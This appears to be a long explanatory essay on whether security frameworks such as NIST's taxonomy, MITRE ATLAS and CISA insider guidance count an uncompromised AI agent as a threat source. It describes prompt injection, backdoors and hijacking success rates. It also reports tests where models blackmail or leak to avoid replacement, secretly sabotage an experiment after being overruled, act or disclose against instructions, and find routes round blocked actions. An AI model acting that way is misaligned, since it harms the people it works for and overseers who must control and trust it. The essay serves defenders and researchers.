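# The AI model as a threat source in security guidance for AI agents

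## What a threat source is, and where an AI model can stand in a threat model

In information security, a threat source is a person, thing or condition that could harm a system. Examples include a thief, a careless administrator, a failing disk and a flood. People who protect computer systems begin by listing threat sources, and they are unlikely to plan for, watch for or report harm from a source that isn't on the list.

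AI agents have made it harder to list threat sources. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human supervision. In 2025 and 2026, standards bodies, industry groups and security agencies in Europe and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published guidance on securing agents. All of these publications list outsiders who attack or trick an agent as threat sources, but only some name harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with as a threat.

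### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, which threat sources could harm it, and how. Much of the American vocabulary for building one comes from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes information security standards for US civilian agencies.

A threat model starts with assets, which are anything the organisation values, from servers and staff to its reputation. A threat source initiates a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability, a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls. The impact is the resulting harm from disclosing, altering or destroying information, or from a system becoming unavailable. Risk combines the size of the impact with its likelihood.

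One event can have many possible sources. NIST's example is a provisioning server (a machine that sets up other systems) going offline. The cause could be a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The server's users see the same outage in all five cases.

The source still matters in a risk assessment because the method of estimating likelihood depends on it. NIST tells assessors to consider intent, capability and choice of target for an attacker, and to use historical evidence or other data for any other source. Both methods are hard to apply to a new kind of agent, because it has a short history and there is no agreed way to interpret its "intent".

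A risk assessment can start from threat sources, from assets and impacts, or from vulnerabilities. NIST warns that this choice can bias the result and leave some risks unidentified, and its remedy is to repeat the analysis from a second starting point. When assessing an AI agent, a team that starts from a list of attackers may miss ways the company could lose its log files without an attacker. It may find them if it also starts from the loss of the files and asks how that could happen.

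### Four kinds of threat source

NIST sorts threat sources into four types:

- **Adversarial** sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Insiders with privileged access belong here, along with competitors and nation-states.
- **Accidental** sources are people who make mistakes in the course of their everyday work.
- **Structural** sources are equipment, software, or controls on power and temperature that fail through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond what the designers expected.
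- **Environmental** sources are disasters such as fires and floods, and failures of outside infrastructure such as the electricity grid.

Only the adversarial type of threat source needs an attacker, so on NIST's account, the absence of an attacker has never been enough reason to leave a harm out of a security risk assessment.

It is less obvious where an AI model fits. NIST defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government that carries out or intends harmful activities, and a model is none of these. Accidental sources are also people. The structural type looks closest because a model is software, but NIST describes software of that type as breaking down. An agent can do damage while running exactly as built, by reading the situation, choosing a means to its goal and carrying it out.

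NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the way attackers respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target or method. A capable agent that meets a blocked route may well try a different one, and in this respect it resembles an adversary more than a flood or a failing disk. An assessor who classifies the agent as a source of equipment failure could miss this.

A security team could still add a model as a fifth type of threat source, because NIST offers its four types as an example for organisations to adapt. NIST itself has not added one. It issued the guide in September 2012 to replace a 2002 version, before the language models that today's agents run on existed. A NIST publication list updated in February 2026 still gives the 2012 text as final, with no draft successor, and the risk-management news that NIST posted up to July 2026 announces no revision.

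### How US law defines a security incident

A threat model covers harms that might happen. To decide whether something that has already happened was a security incident, US federal agencies use the definition Congress enacted in 2014 in section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code.

The definition rests on the three properties that security traditionally protects. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that information is protected from improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can reliably access and use information when they need it.

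An occurrence is an incident if, without lawful authority, it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" any of these three properties, whether of information or of a system that handles it. An occurrence is also an incident if it breaks, or imminently threatens to break, a law, a security policy or procedure, or a rule on acceptable use.

Imminent jeopardy is enough to meet the first part, even without actual damage, but it must arise without lawful authority. A records manager who erases expired files under a valid schedule has therefore caused no incident, although the information is gone. The second part requires only that someone or something broke a rule or was about to. An employee who shares a password against company policy meets it even if no stranger ever uses the password.

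Congress did not mention an attacker in either part of the definition. It used the word "occurrence", which requires neither intent nor a person. Federal procurement officials have since copied both parts into the definitions section of an acquisition rule.

It remains unclear how "lawful authority" applies to software that holds valid credentials. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an account can have permission to use a tool while the task does not authorise every use of it. For example, a purchasing agent's task may allow it to compare offers but not to place an order. Traditional access controls record the permission but usually not the task.

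### How a model comes to do harm

The terms for what can go wrong with an agent fall on either side of one line, which is whether somebody tampered with it.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent's two main parts as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software", which gives the model tools and a range of discretionary actions. An ordinary program follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand, but an agent's model decides the next step from its input text, which mixes the operator's instructions with web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote.

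In prompt injection, an attacker takes advantage of the mixture by planting instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. Security writers call the injection "indirect" when the instructions arrive in a web page, email or file. The attack happens while the agent is running and does not change the model.

Other kinds of tampering happen earlier. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built into a model and that a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, sets off. Poisoned data is one way to install a backdoor, but an employee of the developer could also build one in directly. A poisoner may also simply want a worse model, with no trigger.

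An uncompromised model is one that no attacker has manipulated through prompt injection, poisoning or a backdoor. It can still be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims or uses means that its developers or operators did not intend. A common form of misalignment is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests.

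An uncompromised model can cause harm through unreliability as well as misalignment. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to NIST's request, argues that an agent often produces different outcomes when it repeats the same task under identical conditions. An unreliable agent could archive files correctly one day and erase them the next, causing the same loss as a misaligned agent without having a misaligned goal.

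### Target, conduit and source

A model can stand in three different places in a threat model.

An AI model is the **target** when an attacker wants to damage, corrupt or steal it, for instance by copying its weights (the numbers produced by training). It is the **conduit** when the attacker wants something else and uses the agent's access to get it. It is the **source** when the harm begins with the model's own behaviour, without an attacker.

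A single attack often puts the model in two of these places. Someone who injects instructions into an agent attacks the model's handling of text and then uses the model to reach the company's files, so the model is both target and conduit. The person who wrote the instructions is the threat source throughout. Similarly, when a user orders an agent to break into a competitor's network, the user is the source and the agent is the conduit.

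To tell whether a model was the conduit or the source, an investigator has to trace the action back and ask whether anybody directed it. The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made that question part of the official definition of an "SI control incident" in voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order directs agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The term implies no particular level of capability.

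According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies use the new term "control incident" when the AI system is the source, in contrast to the statutory term "cybersecurity incident", where a system or its information is the target. The AI system's actions in a control incident are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed them. An event can be both kinds of incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions from anyone.

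### One deletion, three sources

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A company runs a maintenance agent on its servers, with orders to keep disk use below 80 per cent and with permission to delete files. One night the agent deletes the security logs, the records of who logged in and what they did. There is no backup. Here are three versions of that night:

| Why the agent deleted the logs | Threat source | Position of the model |
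|---|---|---|
| It read a support ticket in which an outsider had planted the instruction to delete them | The author of the ticket | Target of the injection, then conduit |
| A phrase in a routine file set off a backdoor | Whoever built the backdoor | Conduit, after tampering before delivery |
| The logs were the largest files on the disk, and deleting them met the goal | The model | Source |

The asset, the event and the impact are the same in each case, and only the source differs. Each time, the agent uses a permission wider than its job requires, and the company loses the integrity and availability of its records.

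The case in the last row could also be called human error, an accidental source in NIST's terms, because the operator set a crude goal and granted a broad permission. A good assessment would list that mistake. But the operator never asked the agent to delete the logs. The agent chose that way of meeting the goal, and another agent with the same instructions might have compressed old files or asked for a bigger disk. An assessor who records only the human error has no reason to examine how the agent makes such choices.

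Which defences would have helped also depends on the source. Backups and narrower permissions limit the damage in every version. A filter that screens incoming text for hidden commands could catch the planted ticket, and vetting the model's supplier might uncover a backdoor. Neither measure would help if an uncompromised agent deleted data to free disk space, because there would be nothing planted to find. In that case, the company would need clearer limits on the task, human approval for deletions, or a monitor that treats the agent's own actions as suspect.

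Depending on the threat source, investigators would have to look for an outsider, look for a culprit in the supply chain, or examine the agent's goal and training. They might not know which of these to do, because the deleted logs could have held the evidence.

AI agents have taken unauthorised actions without being compromised by an attacker, at least in testing. Eurasia Review recounts an evaluation from July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. No outside hacker had told it to do this. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards,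 so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

A security team that adopts a published list of threats also adopts its criteria for which of the three deletions counts as a threat.

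## NIST's taxonomy of attacks and MITRE ATLAS: every threat has an attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report, sets out a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS also catalogues such attacks, and comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the federal government. Both assume an adversary. In the example of the deleted security logs, the planted support ticket and the backdoor fit easily into either catalogue, but the agent that deleted the logs to free disk space fits into neither.

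### How NIST classifies an attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn statistically from data. NIST first published voluntary guidelines on these attacks in January 2024 and finalised the current edition in March 2025. Its six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the US and British governments' AI institutes. The guidelines classify each attack on five axes.

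The type of system is either predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates values (as a spam filter does), or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Agents count as generative because they usually run on a language model. The stage is when in the system's life cycle the attacker acts. Poisoning happens during training, and prompt injection happens during deployment.

The attacker's goal is to violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy (this field's usual word for confidentiality). Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it. The attacker's capability is what the attacker can control or reach. With a generative system, this could be the training data, the model's parameters, users' queries, or "resources" such as documents and web pages that the model will read while it works.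 The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box" (full knowledge of the system) to "black-box" (little or none), with "gray-box" for anything in between.

Here is the planted support ticket on each axis:

| Axis | Possible values | The planted ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive, generative | Generative |
| Stage | Training, deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Integrity |
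| Attacker's capability | Control of training data, model or resources; query access | Control of a resource (the ticket) |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, gray-box, black-box | Any; black-box may be enough |

The attacker's goal in the example was an integrity violation, even though the company lost the availability of its logs, because Vassilev and colleagues apply these properties to the AI system itself. The ticket made the maintenance agent work against its intended objectives and for the attacker's, which is how they define an integrity violation. An availability attack would have stopped the company's staff from using the agent, for example by planting an instruction that forbids it to call its search tool. If the ticket had contained an instruction to forward private emails to the attacker, the goal would have been to compromise privacy.

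The backdoor version differs mainly in stage and capability. Somebody acted before deployment and controlled either the training data or the model.

Vassilev and colleagues devote only a short section to agents. They treat an agent as a generative system that is vulnerable to the same attacks as its model, and add that a hijacked agent can use its tools to run code or send data out. They also say that security research on agents is in its early stages, which was a fair description in March 2025.

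The taxonomy's index entry for "Misaligned Outputs" leads to a passage on integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection, not to a discussion of models that pursue unintended aims. In every example given, an attacker causes the misalignment by planting text that makes a model summarise sources wrongly, hide some of them or carry out a malicious task.

### How ATLAS classifies an attack

MITRE defines ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real attacks and from demonstrations by red teams (testers who play the attacker). It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its framework for attacks on conventional computer systems. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide by the training firm CyberDefenders, each column is a tactic, meaning an adversary's goal, and the cells under it are techniques for achieving that goal. In *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the security company Vectra AI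 counts 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies as of November 2025.

To classify the planted ticket in ATLAS, an analyst splits the attack into steps and identifies what the attacker wanted from each. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) supply most of the labels. An attacker who first wanted to learn what the agent can do would use "Discover AI Agent Configuration", which has a sub-technique for the definitions of the agent's tools. The ticket is a form of "LLM Prompt Injection", and the deletion is "AI Agent Tool Invocation". If the attacker had wanted copies of the logs, the last step would have been "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", where exfiltration means getting data out.

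Several of these entries date from autumn 2025. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents. MITRE also renamed an older entry, "LLM Plugin Compromise", as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name no longer implies a problem, since agents routinely invoke tools. But the entry is still part of a matrix of adversary techniques, so it covers tool use that serves an attacker.

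*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a phase of work that ended with the April updates. MITRE and its partners, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter say that agents' independence creates "new opportunities for adversaries" and new risks for organisations, but they mention no entry for an agent that does harm without an adversary.

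MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, would have been a natural occasion for such an entry. In the investigation, published in February, MITRE (2026) mapped the agent's patterns of behaviour to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the ones adversaries rely on. This is useful to defenders who expect attacks on OpenClaw, but it doesn't address what OpenClaw might do unprompted.

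ATT&CK also treats AI as something adversaries target or use. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release added techniques of both kinds and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE presents the release as wider coverage of recent adversary activity.

### Measuring how often attacks succeed

Testers can use a catalogue of attacks to decide what to count. NIST's AI centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published an early count for agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. "Agent hijacking" is its name for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

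The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives an ordinary task from its user and then reads data containing instructions for a malicious task. The testers counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the malicious task. They also wrote new malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending a phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

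The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and then one of the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then developed new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which they were not designed for.

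Nothing about the model changed between the two figures. The low score had mostly measured how little effort anyone had put into attacking it.

When the testers repeated the attacks, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25, because an agent's behaviour varies between attempts.

These percentages are out of date because they describe a two-year-old model. About a year after the first test, the same NIST centre reported a much larger one in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, which ran as coding agents, computer-use agents and agents with other tools. They found at least one successful attack on every model.

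That result is weaker than it may sound, because there were roughly 19,000 attempts per model on average, and one success would be enough to put a model on the list. It also can't be compared with the 81 per cent, which is a rate for one attack on one model. The differences between models are more informative. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. Hijacking therefore remained an open problem in early 2026, and its severity depended a good deal on the model.

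The January 2025 success rate counts only the harmful actions that the testers' planted instructions called for. If an agent ignored those instructions and then wiped a folder that nobody had asked it to wipe, the attack would count as a failure.

### Reasons for cataloguing only attacks

Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave conventional attacks, such as those on the platform that hosts a model, to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. They also exclude design flaws that cause failures when nobody is attacking. A catalogue of everything that can go wrong with an AI system would be much longer and could hardly be sorted by an attacker's goal or knowledge.

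Attacks are also fairly easy to reproduce. NIST released its additions to the test framework as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so other laboratories can run the same injections against newer models. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that rehearse prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the user choose the model.

This advantage is smaller than it looks. Hijacking results also vary from run to run, which is why repeated attempts raised the success rate. The UK institute's evaluation of July 2026 had no attacker, and it could also be repeated. The bigger difference is that someone testing for hijacking wrote the instruction and so knows which act to look for, while someone testing an uncompromised agent has to recognise a harmful act that nobody specified beforehand.

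The most practical argument is that knowing the attack helps in choosing a defence. For indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues list training models to trust some instructions more than others, filtering instructions out of third-party data, and dividing work among models with different permissions. Publishers of training data on the web can provide cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints of the files) so that downloaders can check for tampering. ATLAS also lists mitigations. None of these defences is guaranteed to work. Vassilev and colleagues concede that current measures don't stop every injection, and suggest that designers of systems exposed to untrusted input assume injections are possible.

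### The deletion without an attacker

The agent that deleted the logs because they were the largest files on the disk is a generative system, so an analyst can fill in the first of NIST's axes. The other four cover the stage of the attack and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and they stay blank because there was no attack or attacker. The analyst can't classify the incident in ATLAS at all, because choosing a column requires knowing what the adversary wanted.

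An analyst could work around this by entering the agent as the adversary. Suppose an agent finds its route blocked, searches its own configuration for a password and uses it to get through. The ATLAS technique "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration" describes that act well enough. But the analyst would still have to guess the agent's goal to find the right column, and would be using ATLAS outside MITRE's definition of it.

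Vassilev and colleagues write that a model picks up capabilities and tendencies from its training data, and that its developer may not want all of them. Developers use further training to curb the harmful ones. Vassilev and colleagues focus on attackers who may try to bring those back, but have no category for a tendency that survives the further training and shows itself without an attacker's help.

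Some of their advice would still protect the company. They suggest designing systems assuming that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and that a model able to take undesirable actions may take them. They offer this as protection against malicious users, but if the company had followed it, it might well have withdrawn the maintenance agent's permission to delete security logs. That would have prevented all three versions of the deletion.

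NIST and MITRE leave harms without an attacker out of scope, but they don't deny that such harms are threats. Neither claims in its catalogue that an agent is safe as long as nobody attacks it. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems fail without an adversary, and give inaccuracy as an example. In January 2026 NIST went further in a request for information that cites the taxonomy. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* states that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

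Vassilev and colleagues write in the taxonomy that robustness to attacks may also matter in areas "beyond the remit of security, such as in AI safety". This is harder to read as a mere statement of scope, because it seems to make a misaligned model somebody else's responsibility. But just before that, they call it critical to identify whether AI security has concerns that neither adversarial machine learning nor cybersecurity covers, so they hadn't settled what AI security includes.

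For a security team that uses only one catalogue, it makes little practical difference whether the catalogue omits a threat or rules it out. In May 2026, the Five Eyes cyber agencies advised organisations to use ATLAS. A team that treated it as a complete list of threats would find no entry for an agent that deletes the logs on its own.

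## The model as an insider

Security teams already plan for insider threats, which are people who do damage with access their employer gave them. Some researchers and security officers want to put AI agents in the same category. The maintenance agent that deleted the security logs resembles an insider because it had a valid account and permission to delete files, so it didn't have to break in.

### A definition with room for mistakes

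The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or who has knowledge of them. It defines an insider threat as the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation, "wittingly or unwittingly".

Intentional insiders act for personal gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion. Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Accidental insiders make honest mistakes, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address. An insider can therefore be a threat without malice, as can NIST's accidental threat sources.

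If a human administrator had deleted the logs to free disk space, the deletion would meet this definition, because CISA includes the unintentional loss of an organisation's resources among the harms an insider can cause. The agent is excluded only because the definition refers to a "person".

CISA has since revised its guide to managing insider threats, adding material on AI, remote work and visitor screening, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Rex Booth, the chief information security officer at the software company SailPoint, also counts "machine accounts or AI agents" as insiders. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes his definition as broader than the one the guide explicitly gives.

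*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for counting AI models as insider risks. It reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that can do damage, intended or not. The paper argues that AI models now have this access because the US Department of War runs them on classified networks. As evidence of harmful actions, it cites experiments in which models sabotaged work, leaked information or tried to copy themselves. Most of the government's insider policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover models.

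Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. This is plausible for the effects, since the company loses the same logs either way, but much less plausible for the causes or remedies. They also concede that misbehaviour in a controlled test doesn't mean a model will behave the same way in use.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves afterwards. Its claim that no test before deployment can detect such a threat is therefore true by definition. However, the best-known evidence for the insider analogy comes from tests in which models misbehaved.

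### Sixteen models in simulated companies

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company, where it could read all the mail and send messages without approval. Nobody instructed it to do harm, but it had the opportunity to blackmail an executive in one scenario and to leak confidential designs to a rival in another.

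The researchers varied two conditions. One was a threat to replace the model, and the other was a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. They tried both together, each alone, and neither, with 100 runs per model. These are the rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with conflict only |
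|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, the models behaved properly, apart from a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. This is good evidence that the two conditions caused the misbehaviour within these scenarios. It also means merely coming across a secret didn't lead the models to blackmail people.

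The researchers then told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. With both conditions present, this instruction reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent and leaking from 96 to 75 per cent, which was not enough for a company to rely on.

Anthropic's researchers say they got such high rates by repeatedly adjusting the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave and by closing off the harmless ways of reaching the goal. They also put the important facts close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. Anthropic knew of no comparable case in real use at the time, although agents did breach real companies in 2026.

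### What newer models do

These results come from models that their developers have since replaced. *From 8B to Frontier*, a self-published replication, covers 22 models from nine developers. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of runs in every condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro still blackmailed in 95 per cent of runs and leaked in 97 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 was about as bad.

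The effect of safety instructions also varied widely between models. They cut blackmail by DeepSeek V4 Flash from 95 to 10 per cent, but made no real difference to DeepSeek Chat, which went from 72 to 74 per cent. Test results for one model therefore don't reliably predict how another will behave, even when the same company built both.

Anthropic researchers later attributed Claude's blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat, without the tools an agent uses. The researchers think Claude, faced with a dramatic situation, fell back on patterns from its earlier training text, which included science fiction about AI.

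Training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A far smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users facing dilemmas, worked equally well. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have achieved a perfect score on the original test.

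A perfect score may overstate how well the behaviour was fixed. In the replication, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, and a commenter suspected that this explained its good behaviour. Some evidence supports this suspicion. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, increased its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal signals that it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which had not trained on such scenarios.

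Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, an agent at an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, but its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, and only once. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team each time.

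Another simulation involved a company founder who was hiding a payment to himself. Some models altered the records at his request, which makes the founder the threat source and the model his conduit. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop, which makes the model the threat source. The warning was an unauthorised disclosure of private information by an agent that could have been mistaken, though it may have been morally attractive.

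Lynch and colleagues caution that they were looking for failures and that 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models. Their results show that recent models can still act against the people they work for, but not how often this happens in offices.

### Reading motives into behaviour

A month after Anthropic's study, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compares the research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which trainers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly cued the animals. When the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, he found that they did not support the claim that it had learned language.

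Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They object that many studies lack proper controls and describe models as if they had human motives. They also think an alarming story can make it hard to see that a result is ordinary. For example, a model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend may waver between them without worrying anyone, but the same wavering gets reported as resistance to human control when the instructions are about shutting itself down.

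Critics of the blackmail study mainly object that its scenario ruled out other solutions and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that the study showed models can blackmail, but gave little evidence of how likely they are to do so elsewhere. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster on stage doesn't predict how he will behave at home.

The complaint about controls is a weak objection to this study because Anthropic ran a condition with neither a threat nor a conflict. Summerfield and colleagues say that not all of their criticisms apply to every paper. The complaint that the study is contrived is much stronger, and Anthropic concedes most of it.

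Anthropic partly addressed the idea that its models were playing along by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was a test. This suggests that artificial scenarios could understate the problem. But as Anthropic acknowledges, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The later explanation by Kutasov and colleagues, that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, is also close to the idea that it was playing along.

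Other researchers have mostly replied by trying to produce better evidence:

- *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures the effect of twelve factors across several simulated environments. Threats and conflicts again made unsanctioned behaviour more frequent.
- *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments bear little resemblance to real use, and proposes monitoring real incidents instead.
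- Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of research.

In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, the blogger harrymayne1 reports that some researchers privately thought the criticism missed the point, but finds its core recommendations hard to dispute.

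In threat modelling, the criticism matters more for estimating likelihood than for identifying threat sources. A demonstration that models can act this way is enough reason to list the model as a threat source. Estimating the likelihood takes evidence from conditions like the organisation's own, and a 96 per cent rate in a scenario designed to produce blackmail is almost useless for that.

### Does a threat source need intent?

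The remaining dispute is about concepts, and better experiments may not settle it. One side argues that an uncompromised model should not be listed as a threat source, because a threat requires someone who intends harm and a model has no intentions. On this view, the model's misbehaviour is a product defect that the maker should repair.

The premise about intent adds little to the argument, because neither NIST nor CISA requires intent. Proving that models have none would not exclude them from either agency's definitions. The argument depends on its last step, that the maker should deal with the defect.

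That step has considerable advantages. Kutasov and colleagues were able to find a cause in the training and change it, which no customer could have done. A developer's fix also reaches every customer who adopts the new model. If developers could do this reliably, a company might reasonably treat misalignment like a software bug and install the update.

However, the company has to use the model in the meantime. The replication shows that developers repair their models at different speeds, and the repaired Claude models still interfered without permission in the newer simulations. This behaviour also differs from an ordinary bug, which security teams usually record as a vulnerability that does no harm until some threat source exploits it. In the case of the deleted logs, the agent's own behaviour started the event, and nobody exploited anything.

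The other side argues that security guidance has long counted accidental sources, such as honest mistakes and equipment failures, so it should count a misbehaving model too. This argument justifies listing the model, but only alongside failing disks and mistyped addresses, for which backups and simple checks are often adequate. To justify the precautions that organisations take against a hostile employee, this side also needs the premise that a capable planner, unlike a defect, adapts to defences.

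The argument depends on that premise, and Lynch and colleagues offer some support for it. When managers in the laboratory simulation restricted Gemini 3.1 Pro's right to post objections, it looked for a way to alter the experiment unnoticed. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors about a misreported safety result. When the system blocked the email, the agent gave an employee the evidence and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies.

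When one route fails, an agent may try another that no programmer wrote, so a defender who has blocked one route has to consider what else the agent could reach. Ordinary programs also try other routes, as when a web browser switches to a second server, but a programmer wrote those alternatives in advance, so a defender can look them up.

None of this requires a view on whether the model has real intentions. Comparing it to an actor offers limited reassurance, because an agent has working credentials, and any logs it deletes while playing a saboteur are still gone. Defenders need to know whether an agent's behaviour changes when a safeguard gets in its way, and a company can test that with its own agent. The evidence so far comes from simulations that researchers built to provoke such behaviour, so it would be premature to assume that every office agent adapts like this.

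### Where a model differs from an employee

Even someone who accepts the analogy can't apply an insider programme to AI agents unchanged. Pistillo and colleagues list the measures the US government uses for its staff, such as assessing people before they see secrets, vetting them continuously and monitoring what they do on classified networks. Monitoring transfers fairly easily because an agent's actions leave records, but much of the rest depends on facts about a person's life.

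Vetting is the clearest example. An investigator can check an applicant's debts, references and previous jobs, but a model has no career or private life to check. Pistillo and colleagues would instead use adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour in the setting where the model will work. One advantage over a background check is that an employer can put a model through the same crisis hundreds of times. But the result may not hold after an upgrade. In the replication, safety instructions cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's blackmail rate to 10 per cent but left V4 Pro's at 64 per cent.

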